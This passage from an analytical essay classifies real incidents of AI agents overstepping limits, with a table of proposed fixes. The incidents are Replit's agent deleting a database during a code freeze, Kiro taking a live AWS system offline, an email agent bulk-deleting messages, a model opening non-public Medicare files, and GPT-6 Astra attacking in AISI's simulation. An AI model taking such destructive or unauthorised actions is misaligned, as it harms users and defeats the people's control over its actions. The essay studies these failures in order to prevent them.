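The Medicare case also looks like poor judgement, because OpenAI says that after an ordinary search failed, the model went beyond what it was permitted to do. That conclusion would change if the model had mistaken the files for public ones.

The clearest error is in the Muse incident, in which Robb misunderstood a setting. Meta decided to rewrite the prompt, which suggests that the mistake was easy to make.

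People at AWS made an error in the access settings, but Kiro's decision to delete and rebuild the live environment is harder to classify. That can be a sensible way to repair a disposable test environment. Kiro made a plain error if it mistook the live environment for a disposable one, but showed poor judgement if it had identified that customers were using the system. The public accounts don't show which happened.

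The Replit deletion was probably poor judgement, since Lemkin had repeated the limits and the agent later acknowledged them. But a harness can also lose an instruction. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told her email agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. The model may no longer have had the rule in its context, even though its behaviour looked like defiance from the outside. Someone with access to Replit's logs could check whether Lemkin's freeze instruction was lost in a similar way.

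Clearer labels and prompts can prevent plain errors but do little against poor judgement, which calls for better training or for limits that apply whatever the agent decides.

| Case | What existed | What someone mistook it for | Better explanation | Smallest useful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | An instruction to freeze the code | A technical limit on the agent | Probably poor judgement by the agent; plain error by the user about what the freeze enforced | Make the database account read-only during a freeze |
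| PocketOS | A token that allowed deletion | Authority to delete | Poor judgement, made worse by a plain error about reach | Delay every deletion by 48 hours |
| AWS | Approval for Kiro to make changes | Approval to take a live system offline | Plain error in the access settings; unclear for Kiro's choice | Have a second person approve the specific deletion |
| Muse | A standing "Always" permission | Consent to this price and this disclosure | Plain error by the user, helped by an unclear prompt | State what "Always" covers, and ask separately about the address |
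| Medicare portal | A goal of finding public statistics | A right to open non-public files | Probably poor judgement | Limit the search to published pages, and accept "not found" as an answer |
| GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulation | Skill at security tasks, and an automated reply | Restraint, and approval to attack | Poor judgement, at least where the model recognised the reply as automated | Treat an unanswered request for permission as refused |
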